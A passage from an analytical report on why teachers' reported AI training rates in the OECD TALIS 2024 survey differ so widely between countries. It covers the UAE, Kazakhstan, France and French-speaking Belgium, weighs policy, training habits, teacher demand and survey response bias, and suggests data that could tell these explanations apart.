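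Some regulators are also trying longer courses. Abu Dhabi's regulator offers a course that covers the basics, followed by an intensive bootcamp and a two-week project (Middle East AI News' *Abu Dhabi launches AI training for school teachers*). In February 2026 Dubai's regulator began a four-year programme with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and the DP World Foundation. The Dubai Media Office expects it to reach about 3,600 private school teachers and 80,500 students in grades 6 to 8. The main TALIS survey covers teachers of roughly this age group, so future results could reflect the programme.

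It is hard to judge the quality of this training from attendance figures. Hashem and Fidalgo (2024) describe TransformED, a programme that introduces educators to ChatGPT and other tools, but their account is not independent because they developed the programme themselves at Emirates College for Advanced Education. *Exploring AI integration in United Arab Emirates’ teacher education* (2026), a study in the Cambridge Journal of Education, is more critical. It raises concerns about academic integrity, critical thinking and the loss of human connection, and calls for clear ethical frameworks and policy reform. However, it covers the education of future teachers and does not measure what serving teachers gained from a week of workshops.

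### How Kazakhstan's teachers keep their grades

Teachers in Kazakhstan have a career incentive to keep training. They hold one of five grades, from "teacher" up to "teacher-master", and must confirm or raise their grade at least once every five years. Higher grades bring extra pay. More than 90% of teachers there are offered a development or training plan after an evaluation, according to International Education News' *High satisfaction, high demands and changing demographics* (2025), a summary of the TALIS results.

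This system helps explain why teachers in Kazakhstan take part in so much professional learning, but not why so much of it covered AI. The rules on grades are older than ChatGPT, and a teacher can prepare for the next grade without taking a course on AI.

Teachers in Kazakhstan also have more to learn on the job than teachers in most countries. According to the OECD, fewer than half of the country's lower secondary teachers qualified through a regular teacher education programme, compared with almost four in five across the OECD. Between 40% and 50% qualified through a degree or training in their subject.

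Orleu, the education ministry's national centre for professional development, provides much of the training for serving teachers. El.kz, a Kazakh news site, reported, apparently in 2024, that Orleu had held 2,280 courses for about 60,000 teachers under a free programme that aimed to train 80,000. About 68,000 of the 80,000 places were for school teachers, and most of the rest were for preschool staff.

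Teachers in Kazakhstan were also less likely than most to report barriers to training. The table compares their TALIS answers with the OECD average, using figures from the OECD and The Astana Times' *OECD Survey Shows Notable Progress in Kazakhstan’s Education System*.

| Share of lower secondary teachers | Kazakhstan | OECD average |
|---|---|---|
| Lack of time is a barrier to training | 34% | 63% |
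| Training clashes with work schedule | 26% | almost 60% |
| Training costs too much | 40% | 46% |
| Past year's training improved their teaching | 64% | 55% |

Teachers in Kazakhstan worked an average of 36 hours a week, down from 50 in 2018, one of the largest falls in the survey. Teachers who have more time can take more courses, including ones on AI. But Korea's high AI training rate suggests that spare time isn't essential.

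### What Kazakhstan offered before the survey

Orleu could clearly train tens of thousands of teachers a year, but its totals do not show how many learned about AI, because the 60,000 teachers took courses on many topics. Some also probably attended after the survey.

Astana Hub's *300 Teachers Undergoing Training in AI and GameDev, 19,000 Students Gain Access* describes a six-month pilot course for 180 computer science teachers and 120 Orleu trainers. Technology schools ran it for two government ministries, and the teachers would earn a certificate to teach the basics of AI and game development. The course was due to end on 31 December, apparently in 2024, so it would have started after the survey. Even a year earlier, 180 teachers would have been too few to visibly change the national rate. The pilot might have a larger effect later, when the 120 trainers pass on what they learned.

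The evidence linking policy to the survey result is therefore much weaker for Kazakhstan than for the UAE. Neither Orleu's overall total nor the pilot shows how many lower secondary teachers took an Orleu course that covered AI between March 2023 and May 2024, or how much of the course was about AI. Both would be needed to establish a link.

Teachers' own interest may have mattered more. In TALIS, 59% of teachers in Kazakhstan had used AI in their work, well above the OECD average. Among those who had not, 51% said they lacked the skills, compared with 75% across the OECD. More of Kazakhstan's non-users, 61%, said their schools lacked the infrastructure for AI.

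The share of teachers reporting a high need for training in digital tools also rose by 23 percentage points between 2018 and 2024, one of the largest increases in the survey. Many of these teachers may have looked for help online or from colleagues, and both count as professional learning. If so, a high AI training rate could have developed with little direction from the ministry.

### Kazakhstan's national AI course

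In August 2025, shortly before the school year, Orleu and UNESCO, the United Nations education agency, launched a free AI course for teachers across Kazakhstan (Tengrinews' *Teachers in Kazakhstan have started being trained in AI*). By 11 September, more than 200,000 teachers had completed it and over 140,000 had received certificates, according to The Astana Times. Participation was highest in the city of Shymkent and the Turkistan and Zhambyl regions, all in the south.

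The course reached 200,000 teachers in a few weeks, but it took place more than a year after the survey, so it doesn't explain Kazakhstan's high AI training rate. It shows only that the country has trained many more teachers since. The two figures are easy to connect because the ministry released the first less than a month before the OECD published the second.

Orleu's *Differentiated support for teachers* appears to list this course as "Generative Models and the Art of Prompt Engineering for Teachers". Teachers learn to write better chatbot prompts and to use AI to plan lessons, produce materials and illustrate what they teach. This can save time, but it helps less when students hand in homework that a chatbot wrote.

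Kazakhstan followed its courses with an agreement with OpenAI in late 2025 to give teachers access to ChatGPT Edu, a version of the chatbot for schools and universities. Access could make the training more useful by letting teachers practise what they have learned. It also makes the content of the training more important, since more teachers will rely on the chatbot's answers.

### Outside views of training in Kazakhstan

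In Kazakhstan, 64% of teachers said their recent professional learning had improved their teaching. Among new teachers, 90% rated their initial education as high quality, compared with an OECD average of 75%.

However, an earlier OECD review, *Raising the quality of initial teacher education*, found that almost two-thirds of students in Kazakhstan finished school without mastering basic skills. It recommended better initial training and more support for teachers at the start of their careers. Many things besides teacher training affect students' results, so this finding is compatible with teachers' satisfaction, but it is a reason not to treat that satisfaction as proof of quality. The share of novice teachers with an assigned mentor also fell, from 59% in 2018 to 43% in 2024.

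Neither Kazakhstan nor the UAE took part in the OECD's first test of what teachers know about teaching, which covered eight countries in 2024. The test did not measure knowledge of AI, but taking part would have given some indication of teachers' skills beyond their own opinions of them.

National averages may also hide large differences within Kazakhstan. OCA Magazine's *Kazakhstan's Education System* reports that many teachers in cities are taking up AI, while rural teachers, especially older ones, often struggle with digital methods and may see them as extra paperwork. Internet connections in remote villages are slow and unreliable. Teachers anywhere in the country can enrol in an online course, but those with the worst connections will find it hardest to use what they learn.

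## France and French-speaking Belgium

France had the lowest AI training rate in the survey, at 9%, and the French Community of Belgium had the second lowest, at 16%. Teachers in both answered in spring 2024, so only training after about March 2023 could count. France had no national rules on AI in schools during that period, and its secondary teachers could go a year without training. In French-speaking Belgium, the official list of training priorities predated ChatGPT's release.

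### How French secondary teachers train

In France, training is compulsory for primary teachers but not for secondary teachers, according to *L'intelligence artificielle dans les établissements scolaires, sur le plan administratif et pédagogique* (Montreuil, Volkwein and colleagues, 2025), a report by the education ministry's inspectorate. However, Longuet (2023), a senator who reviewed the training budget, notes that a 2019 act made access to training an obligation for teachers in general. The inspectors still found that many secondary teachers took no courses, and that places often went to people who had already had training.

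In the OECD's TALIS survey, 14.9% of lower secondary teachers in France had done no professional learning in the previous year, compared with 3.5% of primary teachers, according to the University of Liège's analysis for French-speaking Belgium (ULiège, 2026). The OECD average for lower secondary teachers was 4.4%.

But a training obligation would probably have done little to raise the AI figure, because the bigger problem was that very little of the training French teachers did was about AI. The inspectors say primary teachers spend most of their compulsory hours on national programmes in mathematics and French, and Korea was the only system where primary teachers were ahead of lower secondary teachers on AI. Even if every French lower secondary teacher had done some professional learning, and the additional participants had covered AI as often as their colleagues, the rate would have been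 at most 11%.

Several bodies offer courses. Each *académie*, or regional education authority, has an office for digital education and, since about 2022, its own in-service training school. Subject inspectors have a large say in what the school teaches. Réseau Canopé, a state agency, specialises in training on digital tools. Montreuil and colleagues found so little coordination that some training schools didn't know about sessions run by their region's digital office. Some subject inspectors left AI out of the programme because they felt unsure about the technology, or were waiting for proof that it was useful.

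Complaints about the training system long predate AI. IGÉSR, the inspectorate, reviewed the new training schools after two years and repeated parts of its own 2018 analysis, which had found that the criticisms in earlier reports still largely held.

Courses during the school day also meant that pupils missed lessons, because schools rarely found replacements. Pupils in public secondary schools lost 1.3% of their teaching hours in 2023–24, or about 2.7 million hours, because nobody covered for teachers who were away on training, according to DEPP (2026), the ministry's statistics office. Schools covered only 10.5% of short absences of any kind that year, up from 4.5% the year before, according to AEF's *Pacte enseignant, le ministère présente le bilan annuel aux syndicats* (2025).

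The ministry responded by moving training out of lesson time. The rule took effect in September 2024, but every academy had started to reorganise its courses during 2023–24, according to the ministère de l'Éducation nationale's *Préserver les temps d'enseignement en réorganisant une formation continue de qualité*. Teachers answered TALIS in that same school year, so the disruption may have lowered the French rate a little. It isn't clear that pupils gained much, since 1.3% of hours were still lost to training in 2024–25.

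Teachers can also learn about AI without taking a course, and this was probably the quickest way in 2023, when few AI courses existed. The table uses ULiège's figures to show that lower secondary teachers in the two French-speaking systems rarely did so.

| Share of teachers | France | French Community of Belgium | Flemish Community of Belgium | OECD average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Took part in self-initiated learning | 47% | 38% | 62% | 69% |
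| Took part in a teachers' network | 25% | 33% | 53% | 51% |
| Say the courses on offer are not relevant | 56% | 71% | 26% | 34% |
| Say courses are too far away | 50% | 72% | 28% | 31% |

French teachers learned less on their own initiative and took part less in networks, so the share reporting professional learning about AI would probably have been low even if they had been offered the same courses as teachers in other countries. Some may also have experimented with ChatGPT without counting it as professional learning.

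### What France offered on AI before the survey

One in three French people had tried ChatGPT and one in seven used it every week, according to a 2023 poll cited by the Sénat, the upper house of parliament. Teachers, however, had little guidance on using it at work.

One EU-funded project, AI4T, did train teachers in France and other countries to understand AI. Cnesco (2024), a French centre that evaluates school policy, studied its effects. Just before the course, in November and December 2022, only 7% of the French participants rated their knowledge of AI as good or very good, according to AI4T. Teachers who finished the course by February 2023 did so too early for it to count in TALIS.

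The project also put a course online for other teachers to take later. Montreuil and colleagues think such courses suit people who have already begun to think about AI, but make a poor first introduction. They also criticise some training for using exercises such as Nim, an old strategy game that reveals little about how a chatbot works.

The ministry had funded AI software too, but for younger children. Its innovation partnership, P2IA, had been testing programs that adapt exercises in basic skills to each pupil in the first years of primary school. In Singapore, a new tool on the national platform gave lower secondary teachers a reason to learn about AI. Lower secondary teachers in France had no equivalent from P2IA, which did not plan to extend its trials to older pupils until September 2025.

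On 13 March 2024, as the survey was starting, the ministry asked the council that writes the curriculum to make AI part of every subject. The request was about what pupils should learn. Some academies published their own AI guidelines without waiting for national ones, so the guidance teachers received depended partly on where they worked.

The inspectors' survey suggests that the 9% is about right. They questioned teachers in five academies between December 2024 and January 2025, and 467 of the 4,569 who completed the questionnaire, or 10%, said they had had training in AI. Of these, 276 had used online resources. The sample was not random and included teachers at every level of schooling, but the figure was still low more than six months after TALIS.

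### The French Community of Belgium

Belgium's language communities run their own schools, and the French Community is responsible for the French-speaking ones in Wallonia and Brussels. Its teachers have a clear duty to take training, unlike secondary teachers in France. According to ULiège, a 2021 decree requires six half-days for needs shared by a school's staff and allows up to ten more for individual needs. A half-day lasts at least three hours.

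Teachers can carry half-days of training over within a six-year period, so a teacher may do none one year and many the next. This has little effect on a survey that covers only the past 12 months, because only 7.7% of lower secondary teachers reported no professional learning in that time.

The government set 19 broad areas for teacher training in an order of September 2022, about two months before ChatGPT came out, so it could not have planned the list around such chatbots. One of the areas was the digital transition, which could have included a course on AI.

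Schools were also dealing with a new common curriculum. In primary schools, where it was already being introduced, 82% of teachers had training on the curriculum, but only 14% of novice teachers and 8% of more experienced ones had learned about AI. The new curriculum had not yet reached lower secondary schools, where 37% of teachers had training on curricula, so it is less of the reason that only 16% of teachers there had learned about AI.

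Belgium's Flemish Community has a different training system. The government gives each school an annual training budget, and the school writes its own training plan. Teachers can pick a listed course or ask a provider for one that fits their needs. Flemish teachers were far less likely than their French-speaking colleagues to call the courses on offer irrelevant. The Flemish Community ranked 34th for AI training, 18 places above the French Community but still slightly below the OECD average. Letting schools choose may make training more relevant, but two systems are too few to show that it explains the difference in AI training.

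In 2023–24, the French Community's best-known reform lengthened the training of future primary and lower secondary teachers from three years to four and gave them more time in classrooms. It applied only to new students, the first of whom will graduate in 2027, so it could not have affected the 2024 result.

"Professional learning communities" for serving teachers, introduced in 2024–25, also came too late. In these, teachers choose a shared goal and work on it with a facilitator and an expert over three or four days, trying out ideas in class between sessions. This format would suit AI training better than a single lecture, but only 32% of lower secondary teachers in the French Community think it is important for training to last several weeks or more, compared with 42% across the OECD.

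### Why training on digital tools fell in some countries

The low AI rates came after years in which most countries expanded training on digital tools. Participation in this training rose by 12 percentage points on average between 2018 and 2024, but it fell in four countries, and ULiège found no significant change in the French Community. The table combines OECD and ULiège figures to compare possible reasons.

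| | Change in digital training | Did high need for digital training fall? | Did training on student assessment fall sharply? | Teachers with no professional learning, 2018 and 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| France | −6 points | No | Yes | 17.0%, 14.9% |
| Iceland | −11 points | No | Yes | – |
| Sweden | −16 points | Yes | No | – |
| Finland | −25 points | Yes | Yes | 7.2%, 10.5% |

One possibility is that most teachers had already learned what they needed, in which case fewer should want more training. The share reporting a high need for digital training fell in only four systems, including Finland and Sweden. That fits this explanation, although teachers who had lost interest in technology would also report a lower need. France and Iceland don't fit it. In France, only 26% of lower secondary teachers said their initial training had prepared them well to use digital tools, according to Charpentier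 (2021), in *Numérique éducatif*, a ministry summary updated in May 2026.

Budget cuts would probably have affected other topics too. Training on student assessment fell by 16 to 23 points in France, Iceland and Finland, so the decline in those three countries probably had a broader cause than a loss of interest in computers. In France, training on assessment fell much more than training on digital tools.

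It is less clear that money was the cause. Only 16% of French teachers said training cost too much, compared with 46% across the OECD, though this reflects what teachers have to pay more than what the ministry spends. Longuet concluded in 2023 that the main problem in France was the quality of training rather than the resources for it. Transport strikes and the pandemic severely disrupted French training from December 2019 to spring 2021, according to DEPP (2025), but the period covered by TALIS began two years later.

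In Finland, lack of time is better supported than lack of money as an explanation for the 25-point fall. The share of teachers who said training clashed with their work schedule rose by 15 to 20 points, to 67.5%. But the share with no professional learning rose by only 3.3 points, so most of the fall must have come from teachers who still trained but covered other topics.

The third explanation is that schools had begun to doubt the value of screens. French teachers do have doubts, as only about 40% think digital tools improve pupils' results, one of the lowest shares in the survey. But only 36% of lower secondary teachers think the tools distract pupils from learning. Neither figure shows that opinion has changed since 2018 or that doubts led anyone to cut a course. Finland's AI training rate was also slightly above average, which would be surprising if teachers there had turned against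 technology in general.

Saturation is a plausible cause in Finland and Sweden, but in France it seems more likely that training covered fewer topics in general, so no single cause fits all four countries.

### The case for holding back

Many French teachers doubt that AI is useful. According to the OECD, fewer than 20% agree that it helps to create or improve lesson plans, compared with around 90% in the United Arab Emirates and Viet Nam. Only 14% of French teachers had used AI in the past year, so most of these opinions must come from people with little recent experience of it. They could still be right, since a teacher who already has good lesson plans may have little to gain from a chatbot.

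Inadequate infrastructure is another reason to wait. According to Charpentier, half of lower secondary teachers in France said their school lacked the digital infrastructure to use AI in teaching, compared with 36% across the European Union.

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) limits what schools can do with pupils' personal information. Montreuil and colleagues heard worries about the regulation throughout their visits, often as a reason for not using AI. The ministry has a system that passes only the necessary data to software publishers, but it can't control what a teacher types into a chatbot. A teacher who pastes in a pupil's report with the name still on it may break the law without realising.

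The GDPR can't explain France's low rate, however, because it also applies in Slovenia, which ranked 8th for AI training. The regulation is a poor reason to avoid training, since teachers need to learn which data they may enter into AI tools.

The strongest argument for caution is that nobody yet knows which uses of AI help pupils learn. Teachers who tested the P2IA programs often liked them, but the inspectors say the programs' benefits remain unproven. The ministry had not required independent studies of their impact, and planned to do so only in later trials. In the Turkish experiment described earlier, students who practised with a standard chatbot later did worse in the exam. There is also a practical reason to wait, since Korea trained teachers for AI textbooks that lost their official status within months.

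The usual reply is that pupils already use AI. Montreuil and colleagues found that *lycée* (upper secondary) pupils used generative AI widely and regularly, mostly ChatGPT, and outside any rules set by their teachers. The inspectors could not determine exactly how widely, because the academies chose which classes they visited and pupils had reason to hide some uses. They think the lack of clear rules made hidden use more common.

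Several pupils said unprompted that they should not share personal data, and others worried that AI would weaken their learning. One group of struggling pupils pointed out that even with software that adapts to their level, they would still have to do the exercises themselves.

Caution is therefore a good reason not to buy AI software for every school or press teachers to use it in lessons, but a much weaker reason not to train them. Teachers need to know what chatbots can do if they want to keep them out of homework or have to judge whether a pupil wrote an essay. A course could teach this without encouraging anyone to use AI in class.

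### France's response since the survey

In early 2025 the ministry held a national consultation on a draft framework for using AI in schools. Montreuil and colleagues, who wrote their May report just before the framework was published, describe the ministry's general approach as encouraging tools that comply with the law and are under French or European control, without banning the public chatbots that pupils already use. The ministry has since added a guide to research and policy, the Direction du numérique pour l'éducation's *Intelligence artificielle et éducation* (2026), which includes a section on teaching and training.

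France also began training teachers in AI nationwide in 2025, according to European Schoolnet researchers quoted in Yanatma's *How are teachers in Europe using AI in the classroom*. This was too late to affect the 9% figure from the OECD's 2024 survey.

The inspectors wanted to start with a face-to-face session on generative AI for all teachers in every school. Teachers seem to agree on the format, as 68% of those who answered a question about it (2,552 of 3,755) wanted training in their own school. The obstacle is a shortage of trainers. Only 4.5% of the regional training heads and inspectors surveyed said that half of their academy's trainers had received AI training. The state institute that trains school leaders was preparing a course for managers from September 2025, which academies could then pass on locally.

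Later figures on training in France cover all topics together. The ministère de l’Éducation nationale's *La formation continue* reports that 71% of public secondary teachers had some in-service training in 2024–25. In Ipsos bva's *Baromètre sur la formation des enseignants* (2025), 29% of teachers said in December 2025 that they trained at least once a month, up from 23% in May 2023. AI may account for some of this increase, but the survey question was about training in general. The inspectors' 10% is specific to AI but predates the national programme.

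Long-standing obstacles to training remain. When Ipsos bva asked teachers what most often kept them from training, 46% cited a lack of time, 40% cited courses that did not match the reality of the job, and 32% cited the difficulty of training outside lesson time, which is when the ministry now wants them to train.

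## How much of the gap national policy explains

National policy probably explains part of the 67-point gap in AI training between Singapore and France, but nobody has the data to say exactly how much. It is a good explanation for Singapore and state schools in the UAE, and a weaker one for Korea. There is almost no evidence that policy raised the rate in Kazakhstan.

A country's rate could also be higher because its teachers train often on every topic, because teachers who already use AI ask for training, or because its teachers are more inclined to answer yes to survey questions. Several of these could apply in the same country.

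### Policy on AI

If policy drives the AI training rate, countries with high rates should have had a measure that started early enough for the survey and reached enough teachers to raise the national rate, while countries with low rates should have had no such measure. The table shows whether this holds for the four systems at the top of the ranking and the two at the bottom.

| Education system | AI training rate | Early enough? | Large enough? |
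|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 76% | Yes, AI tools from June 2023 | Probably, since all schools used the platform |
| United Arab Emirates | 60–76% | Yes, a training week in December 2023 | In state schools only |
| Korea | 60–76% | Partly, as many courses began in May 2024 or later | Probably not |
| Kazakhstan | 60–76% | No, the national AI course came in 2025 | Not before the survey |
| French Community of Belgium | 16% | No AI programme | No |
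| France | 9% | A few early projects | No |

National policy explains the rates at the bottom of the ranking well, and those of two of the four leading countries reasonably well. But this kind of test tends to favour policy as an explanation, because anyone who looks hard at a country with a high rate will usually find a ministry initiative to credit.

The Korean Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Teacher policies to support the use of digital resources in the classroom* (2025), a summary of an OECD report, says that most countries have national initiatives to help teachers use digital resources well, and that some have initiatives on AI. Schleicher lists five systems with central strategies on digital education. Of the four that took part in TALIS, New Zealand ranked 16th for AI training, but the Flemish Community of Belgium ranked 34th, Italy 42nd and the French Community of Belgium 52nd.

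The Netherlands is a closer counterexample because its policy is about AI. It has set up a National Education Lab AI to study what the technology means for teaching, and the OECD mentions the lab alongside Singapore's AI tools. The Netherlands still ranked 38th for AI training, below the OECD average, though its low response rate makes that position less certain. France came last, even though it had also tested AI software in primary schools and taken part in a European training project before the survey.

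Neither country had tried to train its whole workforce, so these cases don't show that large training programmes fail. But a research lab or pilot project can run for years without reaching most teachers, so the number of national AI initiatives would be a poor guide to the training rate. Ministries' priorities may be part of the reason. In a 2024 OECD survey, education ministries gave lower priority to using digital technology to improve teachers' own learning than to using it to support students directly.

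New Zealand roughly shows how high a country's AI training rate can go without much national direction. It has lagged behind others in developing a national AI strategy, according to School News' *New Zealand teachers use AI more than most OECD countries*. It still ranks 16th, which puts its training rate between 38% and 60%.

If Singapore would have reached a rate similar to the comparison country's without its ministry's measures, those measures added between 16 and 38 percentage points, or about a quarter to just over half of Singapore's lead over France. This estimate is rough because it rests on one comparison with a country where few of the sampled teachers responded.

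### A habit of frequent training

Teachers in some countries do a lot of training on all topics. If this explains the AI figures, the countries where teachers train most overall should have the highest rates of AI training, regardless of national AI policy.

In TALIS, teachers reported whether they had taken part in each of ten kinds of professional learning, such as courses, conferences and visits to other schools. The table shows the systems the OECD names as having the highest and lowest averages, with their places in the AI ranking.

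| Education system | Average kinds of activity | Rank for AI training | AI training rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Arab Emirates | 6 to 7.3 | 2 | 60–76% |
| Kazakhstan | 6 to 7.3 | 4 | 60–76% |
| Uzbekistan | 6 to 7.3 | 5 | 38–60% |
| Shanghai | 6 to 7.3 | 6 | 38–60% |
| Viet Nam | 6 to 7.3 | 9 | 38–60% |
| Lithuania | 6 to 7.3 | 20 | 38–60% |
| Albania | 6 to 7.3 | 23 | 38–60% |
| Finland | Fewer than 3 | 30 | 38–60% |
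| French Community of Belgium | Fewer than 3 | 52 | 16% |
| France | Fewer than 3 | 53 | 9% |

All seven systems with frequent training were above the OECD average for AI. This is unlikely to be a coincidence, because seven systems picked at random from the 53 would all be above the average only about 2% of the time.

However, only two of the seven had AI rates above 60%, so frequent training is not sufficient for a very high rate. It isn't necessary either, because Singapore and Korea also had rates above 60% and were not among the seven. Finland's teachers took part in fewer than three kinds of activity but were still slightly above average for AI.

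A simple calculation suggests how much the habit could explain. Suppose French teachers took part in three kinds of activity on average, and each had the same independent chance, p, of covering AI. The share of teachers who learned about AI would be:

1 − (1 − p)³ = 9%, which gives p ≈ 3.1%

If French teachers had instead taken part in seven kinds of activity, with the same chance of AI coming up in each, the rate would have been:

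1 − (1 − 0.031)⁷ ≈ 20%

If French teachers had done as many training activities as teachers in Kazakhstan or the UAE, the share trained in AI would have roughly doubled but remained far below 60%. They would have needed about 29 activities a year to reach 60% this way. Most of the gap must come from how often training covered AI, or from how teachers answered the question.

The calculation probably understates the effect of the habit, because TALIS counted the kinds of activity teachers took part in, not how often they did so. It counted a teacher who went to eight workshops the same as a teacher who went to one. Teachers who took part in fewer kinds may also have spent longer on each.

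### Comparing AI with other digital training

Another way to allow for the training habit is to divide a country's AI training rate by its rate for training on teaching with digital tools. For the OECD average, this gives:

38 ÷ 67 ≈ 0.57

For every 100 teachers who had training on teaching with digital tools, 57 had learned about AI, though the 57 were not necessarily among the 100. In a country with a higher ratio, more teachers had learned about AI than expected from the share trained to teach with digital tools.

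The share of teachers trained on digital tools cannot exceed 100%, so the ratio has a minimum in each of the leading countries. Singapore's ratio would be 0.76 even if every teacher there had this training, and the ratios for Korea, Kazakhstan and the UAE must be above 0.60. All four are therefore above the OECD average of 0.57.

France's ratio would match the average only if no more than 16% of its teachers had training on digital tools. France had the lowest rate of such training in the survey, according to the OECD, but the rate is unlikely to have been as low as 16%, because about one in five French teachers had training on students' social and emotional learning, a less common topic than digital tools across the OECD. If the French rate for digital tools was 45%, for example, the ratio would be 0.20.

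The ratio removes the effect of anything that raises both kinds of training in the same proportion, such as a law that gives all teachers more days for courses. It still reflects everything specific to AI, including government policy on AI, teachers' curiosity about ChatGPT and a wish to seem up to date.

Dividing the AI rate by the digital rate does not fully remove the effect of a general tendency to answer yes. Suppose a country's true rates match the OECD averages, but half of the teachers who should answer no to each question answer yes. Its AI rate would rise from 38% to 69% and its digital rate from 67% to about 84%. The ratio would rise from 0.57 to 0.83 with no difference in AI training, because the AI rate started lower and had more room to grow.

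Viet Nam is a better comparison. It had the highest rate on six of the eight training topics in the OECD's launch slides, including digital tools, but ranked ninth for AI. The four leaders therefore all had higher AI rates than Viet Nam, though none had a higher rate for digital tools.

If a country's teachers train more in general, or are more inclined to answer yes in surveys, its figures should be higher for both AI and digital tools. That doesn't explain why four countries were ahead of Viet Nam on AI when none was ahead on digital tools. The difference must come from something specific to AI, which could be policy or teachers' own interest.

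### Demand from teachers who already use AI

Teachers who have started using a chatbot may look for a course on it, and their schools may arrange one. If this demand drives the AI training rate, school systems where many teachers use AI should have high training rates, and few teachers should be trained in AI without having used it.

The strong link between training and use across countries fits this explanation, but it would also appear if training led teachers to use AI. *The Relationship Between Korean Primary School Teachers' Participation in AI-Related Professional Development* (2026) also found the link among individual teachers, after controlling for their administrative workload, beliefs about AI and confidence in their teaching, and for their schools' openness to innovation.

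Several systems don't fit. The table compares AI use, mostly from figures in Yanatma, with what is known about AI training.

| Education system | Used AI | Had AI training |
|---|---|---|
| Albania | 52% | 38–60% |
| Czechia | 46% | 38–60% |
| Malta | 46% | 16–38% |
| Romania | 46% | 16–38% |
| Korea | 43% | 60–76% |
| Finland | 27% | 38–60% |
| French Community of Belgium | 23% | 16% |
| France | 14% | 9% |

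Teachers in Romania were far more likely than teachers in Finland to have used AI, but less likely to have learned about it. In Korea, more than a quarter of the teachers who had learned about AI had not used it, so demand from existing users cannot explain their training. In New Zealand, by contrast, 69% of teachers had used AI, according to School News, so at least 9% of all teachers there had used it without recent training.

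Teachers' hopes that AI will save them time don't explain the ranking well either, though such hopes might also lead teachers who haven't used AI to want training. Education International reports that teachers in Korea, Japan and South Africa do much more administrative work than average and are more likely than average to believe AI could automate such tasks. Yet Korea ranked 3rd for AI training, South Africa 14th and Japan 49th.

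Teacher demand could still plausibly explain the above-average training in countries such as New Zealand and Australia, where AI use was very high. But TALIS didn't measure how often teachers used AI, as Martina Di Ridolfo of the European Trade Union Committee for Education told Yanatma, so this is hard to test. A teacher who tried ChatGPT once counts the same as one who uses it every day, but is probably much less likely to ask for a course.

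### How teachers answer surveys

The OECD warns that culture can affect self-reported answers. One possible cause is agreement bias, a tendency to agree with a statement whatever it says. If this explains the AI figures, teachers in countries with high rates should also agree more with other statements, even when those statements conflict with each other.

TALIS allows a test of this because it asked teachers about both the benefits and the risks of AI, and teachers who agree with everything would score high on both. In *Teachers' Perceived Benefits and Risks of AI Across Fifty-Five Countries*, Tao, Viberg and colleagues (2026) separately averaged each teacher's answers to five statements about benefits and five about risks. The benefits included help with lesson plans and support for individual students. The risks included students passing off others' work as their own and threats to students'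 data privacy.

Teachers in Kazakhstan, Uzbekistan, Azerbaijan and Viet Nam scored high on seeing benefits in AI and low on seeing risks. Teachers in France and most Nordic countries saw fewer benefits and more risks. These patterns count against agreement bias as an explanation for Kazakhstan's high AI training rate or France's low one, because French teachers readily agreed with statements about risk.

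The results for Singapore are less clear. Chan's *Three-quarters of Singapore teachers use AI, more than double overseas peers* reports that 82% of teachers there agreed that AI helps them write or improve lesson plans, compared with about half across the OECD. Singapore's teachers were also more likely than those in any other system to agree that AI makes incorrect or inappropriate recommendations. Agreement bias could explain both results, but so could experience, since three-quarters of Singapore's teachers had used AI and many had probably seen it make mistakes.

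Some teachers may instead give the answers they think their ministry wants. Where the government promotes AI, they would then praise it, play down its risks and say they had been trained in it. Kazakhstan's results fit this pattern, but they would look the same if teachers there were enthusiastic about AI. Korea's and Singapore's results don't fit it. Korean teachers were the most likely to agree that AI amplifies biases, which teachers trying to please a government that was introducing AI textbooks would be unlikely to say. No single way of answering surveys explains all four high rates.

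These tests use opinions, whereas teachers answering the training question reported a fact. That should leave less room for bias, though teachers still had to decide whether a brief mention of AI counted as training.

A different TALIS question shows how much wording can matter. In 2018 teachers were asked whether any of their training had had a positive impact on their teaching, and 82% said yes. In 2024 they rated the overall impact on a four-point scale, and 55% chose one of the top two answers. The OECD says the results are not comparable. At least some of the difference probably arose because one useful activity was enough for a yes in 2018. One session was likewise enough for a yes to the AI question.

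Even so, differences in how teachers answer surveys are unlikely to explain most of the gap between Singapore and France. If teachers in the two countries had the same experiences and only described them differently, at least 67 in every 100 would have had experiences that a Singaporean teacher would call training in AI and a French teacher would not. That is hard to believe, especially as French inspectors got 10% in their own survey, close to the 9% in TALIS.

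A smaller effect is quite possible. The training habit could also look more important than it is, because the number of activities comes from ten yes-or-no answers by the same teachers who reported whether they had trained in AI. A teacher who tends to say yes would report more kinds of activity as well as training in AI.

### Data that would separate the explanations

Course records would be the most direct evidence. In Serbia, teachers register for courses on a national platform and receive official certificates. Japan launched a platform in 2024 where teachers can record the training they complete, and the OECD suggests using it to evaluate policy.

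A ministry with course attendance records could count the lower secondary teachers who took a state AI course in the 12 months before the survey. Suppose 60% of teachers said they had learned about AI. If 50% had taken a state course, policy would be a convincing explanation for that figure. If only 5% had, most of the teachers who said they had learned about AI must have done so in other ways or overstated their training.

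Governments' headcounts are too imprecise to show how much of the gap national policy explains. UNESCO reports that over 324,000 teachers in Kazakhstan registered for the national AI course, but only about 200,000 are known to have completed it. Anyone comparing the course with TALIS would have to choose between registrations and completions, then exclude primary teachers and those who took it outside the relevant 12 months.

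Researchers could also use attendance records to measure answering style directly. They could ask teachers who are known to have attended a training whether it included AI. If a ten-minute mention of AI led teachers in one country to say yes and teachers in another to say no, researchers could estimate how much this difference affects the national figures.

Another round of TALIS would also help, because researchers could compare changes over time. If each country's teachers keep the same answering habits, those habits will largely cancel out in that comparison. France has introduced national AI training since 2024, so if national policy makes a difference, reported training should rise more there than in similar countries without a programme.

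The comparison matters because AI training will probably have increased almost everywhere. For example, if the OECD average rose from 38% to 60% and France's rate rose from 9% to 31%, both would have gained 22 percentage points, and the French programme would have had no visible effect. A rise to 50% in France would be stronger evidence of an effect, though countries with low rates also have more room to catch up.

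Comparing regions of one country would avoid most cultural differences. If a government trained teachers in half its regions a year before the rest, a survey during that year could show whether the early regions had higher rates. Ideally, the government would choose the early regions at random. Otherwise it might start with the most enthusiastic ones, and their rates would probably have been higher anyway.

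TALIS samples are too small to detect the effect of a regional programme unless that effect is large. At the illustrative design effect of 2.9 used earlier, a region with 20 schools and 400 teachers would have an effective sample of only about 138. If 38% of teachers said yes, the margin of error would be about 8 points for one region and about 11 for the difference between two. A 30-point increase from a programme would be easy to detect, but a 5-point increase would not.

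A cheaper improvement would be to ask teachers how many hours their AI training took and who provided it. The OECD already asks about hours in its Survey of Adult Skills, where teachers' most recent training activity lasted 26 hours on average. The answers would still be self-reported, but they would distinguish a ministry's course from private study.
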